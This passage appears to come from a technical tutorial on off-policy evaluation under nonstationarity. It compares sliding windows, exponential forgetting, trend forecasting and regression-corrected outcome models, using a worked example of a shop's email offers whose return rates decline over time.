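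No estimator can handle every kind of drift. If success rates jumped unpredictably every day, yesterday's records would be useless. Each of the following methods therefore assumes some regularity in how outcomes change.

### Forgetting old records

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, assume that a policy's value changes by at most k from one record to the next. They study two ways to favour recent records:

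- A sliding window averages the weighted outcomes of the latest τ records and ignores the rest.
- Exponential forgetting multiplies each record's influence by α, a number slightly below 1, every time a new record arrives.

For a window of τ records, the bias is at most k(τ − 1)/2 and the variance is σ²/τ, where σ² is the variance of one weighted outcome. Under plain weighting of all t records, the bound on the bias is k(t − 1)/2, which grows with the log. Their formulas also imply that, in a long log, exponential forgetting has the same variance and bias bound as a window of (1 + α)/(1 − α) records, or about 20,000 records when α is 0.9999.

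To see the trade-off, suppose version 1 sends 100,000 emails over a year while offer B's return rate falls steadily from 60% to 40%. The value of version 5 then falls from 0.59 to 0.41. The errors below are in percentage points, for estimates of that value at the end of the year, calculated assuming that outcomes arrive immediately and σ² stays constant.

| Latest records used | Error from drift | Standard error | Combined error |
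|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 50,000 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 9.0 |

The combined error is lowest when τ is about the cube root of 2σ²/k², or 14,000 records here. If version 1 had sent B half of the time instead of a tenth, σ² would be much smaller, the best window would have 7,300 records, and the combined error would be 1.1 points. Drift therefore does more harm when the policies differ greatly, because the analyst has to include older records to get a stable estimate.

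A delay makes this worse. If outcomes take 60 days to arrive, the newest complete record is 60 days old. If the decline continues at the same rate, version 5 loses another three points in that time, and no choice of window removes the resulting error. The best window shrinks to about 8,200 records, and the combined error doubles to 4.4 points.

Jagerman and colleagues tested both methods on data from LastFM, a music site, and Delicious, a bookmarking site. They simulated a user whose tastes shifted, either gradually or in jumps, through those of ten groups over a million interactions. A recommender had to pick the one suitable item out of 25. The logging policy chose its preferred item 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The table shows each method's typical error in percentage points of the success rate, converted from its mean squared error.

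| Data and kind of change | Plain weighting | Sliding window | Exponential forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, gradual | 7.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| LastFM, jumps | 8.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| LastFM, no change | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Delicious, gradual | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Delicious, jumps | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Delicious, no change | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Forgetting old records helped even when users' tastes changed suddenly, although sudden changes violate the assumption behind the bounds. When nothing changed, forgetting discarded useful records and increased the error. An adaptive version estimates the speed of change by comparing two moving averages from different times, then adjusts the window. It reduced the losses when nothing changed but had mixed results elsewhere.

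The researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest errors, which required knowing the true success rates. The best window was 10,000 records for LastFM and 50,000 for Delicious. An analyst without the true rates could easily choose a worse window. The logging policy also stayed the same, so the test doesn't measure how well forgetting works when the policy keeps changing.

### Forecasting the trend

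Averaging over a recent window gives an estimate that is out of date whenever there is a trend. Thomas and colleagues (2017) instead estimated the target policy's value separately for each past period and used time-series forecasting to predict its future value. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes the aim as predicting a policy's performance in the next episode, and says the difficulty ranges from trivial to completely intractable. The problem is easy when there are few situations and actions, change is slow and the policies are similar. In digital marketing, however, media coverage can suddenly change public opinion of a product.

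The shop could compute twelve monthly estimates of version 5's value from last year's emails, each with a standard error of about 2.3 points, and fit a straight line to them. Extending the line across the 60-day delay gives a forecast for today with a standard error of about 1.7 points. That is much better than the best window's 4.4 points, provided the decline has continued at the same rate. If the decline stopped when the last complete record was made, the forecast is three points too low.

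When there is no trend, the line's forecast is less precise than the plain average of the year's records. Its standard error is still 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 for the average, because the analyst has to estimate the slope even though its true value is zero.

A trend may also depend on the old policy. If customers got tired of B because version 1 sent it to them repeatedly, the monthly estimates still show only how B performed among customers who received it rarely. Version 5 would send it nine times as often, so B's performance could decline much faster than the trend line. Reweighting single emails doesn't correct for this, because the decline depends on the emails customers received earlier.

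The original evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Jagerman's group points out that Thomas and colleagues used proprietary advertising data and one public simulation, in which a car has to climb a hill. The method's computing time grew with the square of the number of iterations, which limited it to a few thousand iterations.

Some changes repeat. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) uses recurring patterns, such as seasons, weekdays and holidays, to estimate a policy's future value. Last December's records may be more useful than this October's for estimating that value next December. A competitor's new offer doesn't follow a recurring pattern, so this approach wouldn't predict its effect.

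### Correcting old predictions with fresh records

Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, train an outcome model r̂ on old records and correct its errors using only records from the current period. Outdated predictions increase the variance but add no bias, because the correction measures their error under present conditions.

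In the shop, a model trained on last year's records predicts 60% for B and 50% for A, so it values version 5 at 0.59. B's return rate has since changed to 40%. In fresh records from version 1, the model's weighted error averages 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.18, and adding this to 0.59 gives a corrected estimate of 0.41. With 1,000 fresh records, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for plain weighting of the same records.

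Liu and colleagues then improve the old predictions by fitting a simple regression on the fresh records:

new prediction = β₁ + β₂ × r̂

If all success rates have fallen by five points, β₁ becomes −0.05 and β₂ stays at 1. If all have halved, β₂ becomes 0.5. If the old predictions have become useless, β₂ becomes 0, which leaves the self-normalized estimator. Plain weighting sets both to 0, and the ordinary doubly robust estimator sets β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1.

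Fitting these two numbers to the same records that correct the predictions adds a small bias, which disappears as the number of fresh records grows. Liu's group proves this and provides confidence intervals that are valid in large samples. The analysis assumes that outcomes stay constant within each period, such as a day or a week, and that the analyst knows when each period starts and ends.

In their simulated recommendation tests, the new estimator was more accurate than sliding windows and gave narrower intervals that were still valid. Even a short sliding window could be biased enough to make its intervals invalid. But old records can't entirely replace fresh ones. In the shop, with 1,000 fresh records, even perfect predictions would only reduce the standard error from 4.7 to 4.4 points.

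Slow outcomes limit this method more than the others because it requires outcomes from the period it evaluates. The shop's newest complete 60-day outcomes come from emails it sent two months ago, so the corrected estimate describes version 5's value at that time. The shop could apply the method to last week's clicks, but it would have to use the old relationship between clicks and orders to convert one into the other, and it would have to wait another 53 days to check whether that relationship still holds.
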